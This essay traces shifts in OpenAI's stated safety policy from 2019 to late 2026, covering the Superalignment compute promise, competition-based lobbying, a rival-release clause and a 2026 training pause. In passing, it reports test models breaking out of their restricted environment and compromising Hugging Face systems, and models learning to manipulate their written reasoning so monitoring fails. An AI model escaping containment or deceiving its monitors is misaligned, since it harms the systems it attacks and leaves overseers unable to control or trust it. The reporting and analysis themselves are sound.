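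Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the 2019 release, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Brundage argued that the release was already incremental, with OpenAI sharing lessons at each step, and so was an early example of iterative deployment. He was more worried that if OpenAI treated the caution of 2019 as a mistake, people who wanted to delay a future model would need strong evidence of imminent danger, and the company would keep releasing models unless they had it.

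Brundage is right about the history. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps over nine months and watched for misuse in between, which is iterative deployment by any ordinary reading. Altman nearly conceded this in Our Principles, where he wrote that the GPT-2 release "led to us discovering the strategy". He still wrote that the original fear was, "obviously in retrospect", "a misplaced worry". But a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, and OpenAI learned that GPT-2 was fairly harmless partly by releasing it slowly.

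OpenAI has a better answer on the burden of proof. Elsewhere in the 2025 post, it wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize" and that it aims to work on safeguards even for risks that aren't yet causing harm. That is close to what Brundage wanted. But in the same post, OpenAI presents its one historical example of acting early as an example of an outdated way of thinking.

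OpenAI also seems to have edited the disputed passage. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critique by thezvi, quotes a different version. In that version, the discontinuous view leads to caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power, and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. On the current page, the caution is "outsized" and produces safety lessons, and OpenAI "initially didn't release" the model. All three changes bring the passage closer to Brundage's account. The page has no note of an edit, so it is unclear whether his criticism prompted the changes.

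### Superalignment and the 20% promise

Most of what OpenAI wrote about caution concerned what it would do in the future, which made it hard to test. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this complaint about "Planning for AGI and beyond" in March 2023, comparing it to an imagined ExxonMobil statement that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The best reply is that OpenAI didn't think it could do the safety work first and build the models later. "Planning for AGI and beyond" said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Whether that was sincere depends on how much of its resources went to safety, and OpenAI gave a figure for this four months later.

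OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". It said that existing methods rely on people to supervise AI, and that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, check it for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and then run it on large amounts of computing power. To test these checks, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the checks caught them.

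The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, spread over four years, and none of what it acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the full 20% would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even that. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike announced their departures. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, six people familiar with the team all told Kahn (2024) that it never got close to 20%. They also said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. According to one of them, OpenAI never told the team how the 20% would be calculated, so in theory the company could have left most of the computing power for the fourth year. That might mean OpenAI didn't technically break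 its promise, but it doesn't explain why leaders rejected requests from a team that was far below its allowance.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that OpenAI would have to keep strengthening its safety work as the stakes rose. They emphasised rigorous testing of models in development and a "very tight feedback loop". This was a defensible research strategy, similar to the one OpenAI set out in March 2025, but it didn't address the 20%. That promise was the easiest to check of the safety promises discussed here, and the available evidence indicates that OpenAI broke it.

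### From AGI to superintelligence

In a footnote to the Superalignment post, OpenAI said it wrote "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to "stress a much higher capability level", because it was unsure how fast AI would develop and preferred to aim at the harder problem. The Charter doesn't use the word "superintelligence". It appears three times in "Planning for AGI and beyond" and was in a post's title by May 2023. "Planning for AGI and beyond" also loosened OpenAI's definition of AGI to systems "generally smarter than humans".

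After that, OpenAI's use of the word "superintelligence" rose and fell, and the danger attached to it changed. In July 2023 OpenAI's main fear was an AI system "going rogue", possibly causing human extinction. Altman used the word once in Our Principles, to warn of a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence, a danger that exists even if the AI works as intended.

Altman and Pachocki didn't use the word in *Built for broad benefit* on 8 June 2026, although the post's three goals would require very advanced AI: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and the personal AGI. (TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* gives the post's title as "Built to benefit everyone", so OpenAI probably retitled it.) The first goal revives and broadens the central idea of Superalignment. In 2023 OpenAI wanted an automated researcher to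 work on alignment, but by 2026 it wanted one to speed up AI research in general and hoped that alignment would benefit too. Altman and Pachocki thought that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's original deadline.

By the autumn, the older fear of machines smarter than people had returned. Pachocki wrote about machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and on 30 November Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI, which had been willing in the Charter to let another project build AGI first, was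 now willing, at least in writing, for nobody to build superintelligence.

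## How did it come to argue from national competition, and then for slowing down?

In "Governance of superintelligence", published on 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI projects. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and could inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits of them and restrict their deployment. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast the best systems improved each year.

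They didn't want much weaker technology held to standards similar to those for superintelligence, and The Decoder quoted their warning not to "water down the focus" by doing so. They also didn't propose a complete stop, because they thought it would be risky and might require something like a global surveillance regime. The post described governments as possible partners and overseers, but within two years OpenAI was writing much more about competition between them.

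### Competition between states enters the posts

The first sign came in January 2024, when OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It told reporters that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, a US military research agency. The change allowed a new kind of customer, but in making it OpenAI did not say which country should lead in AI.

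In October 2024, OpenAI wrote in "OpenAI's approach to AI and national security" that democracies should keep the lead in developing AI, and that the technology could help protect people and deter adversaries. Democracies could in principle lead and still agree to limit how fast they develop it, but such a limit becomes harder to justify because they would lose some of their lead if a rival state ignored it.

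In March 2025 OpenAI turned this view into a list of requests, in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It argued, roughly, that the US was only narrowly ahead of China in AI, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown, and that if China took the lead, AI would serve authoritarian rather than democratic ends. OpenAI therefore asked the federal government to override state AI laws, protect developers' right to train on copyrighted material, and speed up the building of data centres and power supplies.

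The premise was reasonable, because DeepSeek's R1 model, released that January, came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. But all three measures would have helped OpenAI whether or not they helped the US.

The step to state law is probably the weakest. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year, but most bills never pass, and many of these had little to do with the most capable models. State laws also apply to Chinese companies that do business in those states, although they are harder to enforce against a developer abroad. OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return for relief from state laws, so the deal could have removed binding rules without replacing them. Fifteen months later, OpenAI was supporting several state safety measures.

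On training data, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use everything and American developers lost the protection of fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This assumes that developers who couldn't use works for free couldn't use them at all. OpenAI was already paying several publishers for their material, so part of the dispute was about who should pay. The argument is stronger for the huge number of works whose owners nobody could realistically find and pay. OpenAI also had a direct interest in the fair use question, because it was defending itself against copyright lawsuits at the time.

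The case for infrastructure is the strongest, because computing power drives progress. Pachocki later described new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way to larger computers. Slow permits and power shortages could therefore make a country lose its lead. But if both countries build faster, each has less time to make its systems safe. OpenAI had feared this kind of race in its Charter, and the yearly limit from 2023 was meant to prevent it.

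### The clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its own safety rules. It added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a more protective level".

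This clause makes some sense, because withholding a dangerous capability protects the public less if anyone can already get it from a rival. But a second source can still add risk, especially if it is cheaper or has many more users. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards everywhere. OpenAI had committed in the stop-and-assist clause to give way to a careful rival, whereas this clause let it relax its own standards if a rival was careless.

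OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced using or withdrawing the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, so the clause was presumably still in force. In August the company promised a broader approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook, although OpenAI wrote only that it would "evolve" the framework. It is unclear whether the clause will survive. It was written for risks that follow a release, and it offers little guidance on models causing harm while still in training or testing, the problem that came to dominate 2026.

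### From a possible slowdown to an actual pause

The idea of a slowdown returned before those incidents. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement. It also wanted leading labs to agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce racing.

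For existing AI, though, OpenAI still wanted few new rules and no "50-state patchwork". It reconciled the two positions by distinguishing AI that develops like earlier technologies, which ordinary policy can handle, from superintelligence that arrives too fast for society to adapt. The 2023 post had made a similar distinction. But OpenAI didn't say how anyone would know that such superintelligence was near, and a government that waits until this is obvious may have too little time to write rules.

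In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their restricted environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. In early August OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development because of safety concerns.

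OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its later account, *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, which says OpenAI paused the training "after the recent Hugging Face incident". The company had begun restricting its training systems on 20 July, more than two weeks before the finding about Astra.

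The same post has the best evidence of how much OpenAI slowed down. Training of this kind fell sharply after 20 July. But in the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore changed which models OpenAI trained much more than how much training it did. That could still reduce the danger if most of it comes from the strongest model, but "pause" overstates what happened that week. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, partly because OpenAI had more computing power than before.

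### "An Alien Mind" and the new policy

Pachocki's "An Alien Mind", published on the same day as the figures on research acceleration, gave a technical reason for caution. OpenAI mainly checked whether its training had worked by monitoring a model's written reasoning, and its tests showed that this was becoming less reliable. This is partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it down.

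Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In his view, the best argument for continuing quickly was that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI against dangerous systems built by others. He accepted this need but wrote that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

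Three days later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) turned this into policy recommendations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had also signed the Action Plan proposals. He now asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and called for national and international standards on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that OpenAI should slow down if it couldn't otherwise meet a safety standard.

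The table shows how far the company's position on regulation moved. The June 2026 entry comes from a policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published before the Hugging Face incident.

| Date | State laws | Federal rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Override them | A voluntary partnership with developers |
| November 2025 | No "50-state patchwork" for existing AI | Few new rules for existing AI, but close work with governments on superintelligence |
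| June 2026 | Support three state safety measures, then override such laws once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Government evaluations of the most capable models |
| September 2026 | Support four more bills, and let states raise standards until Congress acts | Mandatory safety requirements, and shared standards on when to slow or stop |

On 28 September OpenAI went further on training, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Unlike iterative deployment, a safety case requires the developer to show beforehand that going ahead is acceptable. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it was not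 yet promising to meet that standard.

Later in the year the proposals became both more practical and more ambitious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes controls at each stage from research to public release, including isolated training environments and close monitoring. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that would require labs to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. As Constantin reported, they also wrote that another pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind.

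Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Different labs could report it, but it may miss what matters most, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it much better at predicting text. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

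That is a little harsh, since a framework can be published before its numbers are set. But Anthropic, a rival, was more specific on the same day. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a promise by its head, Dario Amodei, that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. Two weeks is short, but outsiders can at least ask whether Anthropic kept the promise.

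### What didn't change

OpenAI's new policy still rests on competition between countries. In September Lehane called democratic standards for AI "essential to American leadership", because people and institutions won't adopt technology they don't trust. He was now arguing for stricter regulation from the same need to lead that he had used in 2025 to argue for lighter regulation. He didn't mention China in the September post. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* combined a call for international standards with a section headed "The United States should lead". In the November post on superintelligence, OpenAI also wrote that countries have "a growing stake" in developing the most capable systems.

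The new version of the argument is plausible for adoption, since a hospital or a bank may well prefer a model that independent experts have tested, but it works less well for a slowdown. If a safety standard requires American labs to stop while Chinese labs carry on, customers' trust may not make up for the lost time. Lehane answered that compatible international standards would be necessary, which comes close to the 2023 proposal. But he gave no reason to expect China to agree to them, and that difficulty had made competition such an effective argument in 2025.

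OpenAI also kept working towards the technology it was most worried about. In September it reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It still aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday by a human researcher. OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

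Pachocki said that OpenAI focuses on self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but that greatly accelerating such research might not be the right choice for the field as a whole. This is a fairly candid description of a collective action problem, in which each lab speeds up because the others do, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. The problem supports his call for binding rules, and it also means that OpenAI's warnings alone are unlikely to slow OpenAI much.

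OpenAI also kept selling its products. Two days after "An Alien Mind", Friar (2026) promoted Astra to businesses in *The Work Now Within Reach* as the "most intelligent and aligned model" in the world. Pachocki had also called Astra better aligned than its predecessor, but he had warned that OpenAI's ability to check such claims was declining.

### Evidence, pressure or self-interest?

OpenAI says its policy changed because AI became more capable, and much of the record fits this explanation. The company had raised the possibility of a slowdown eight months before the Hugging Face incident, so the idea didn't come from the incident. OpenAI also published results that were awkward for it, including that its monitoring was weak and that the Astra restrictions had a small net effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, called Pachocki's essay "an excellent warning".

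But pressure probably explains much of the timing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the August pause as one of several measures that labs took after a string of incidents, and concludes of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Members of Congress were meanwhile preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Pressure also came from employees. Clark reported that about 1,337 people at OpenAI and other labs had asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

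Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed to a more mundane constraint, a shortage of computing power so severe that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan while Altman was discussing a joint pause with rivals. A company in that position loses less by delaying a large training run. But the shortage came after Astra's launch, and in August OpenAI had mostly moved the restricted computing power to other training, so the shortage is weak evidence about the earlier pause.

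The remaining suspicion is that OpenAI wants rules that suit a company already in the lead. A limit on capability could keep the leaders ahead, and large companies can absorb costs that would put a smaller one out of business. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Lehane answered that the requirements should apply only to the few labs building the most capable systems, and that they shouldn't entrench incumbents or restrict open models in general. He also said that public standards would replace rules the labs now write for themselves. Exempting small developers answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help a company that grows large enough to challenge the leaders. Self-interest also can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was a leading company in March 2025 too and asked for nearly the opposite.

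The details of the rules would be better evidence of OpenAI's motives than its general call for them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) credited OpenAI's governance blueprint as one of the first comprehensive frameworks from a frontier developer. But it found that the blueprint included only a single principle on liability for severe harm, which would create consequences for failing to meet the other duties. It also noted that with roughly five frontier labs to assess, government assessors might be faster and more independent than the private ones OpenAI preferred.

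The endorsements in September are OpenAI's most concrete answer. Lehane wrote that the company "did not endorse in the past" some of the four California bills, and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. That is a real change, but it required fairly little of OpenAI. All four bills had already passed the legislature. One would set up a process for approving independent assessors, another would regulate AI auditors, and a third would cover companies that make synthetic DNA. Only the fourth, on children's use of companion chatbots, would put its main duties on companies like OpenAI, and OpenAI had recently signalled its support for that one. Lehane didn't say which of the bills the company had not endorsed before.
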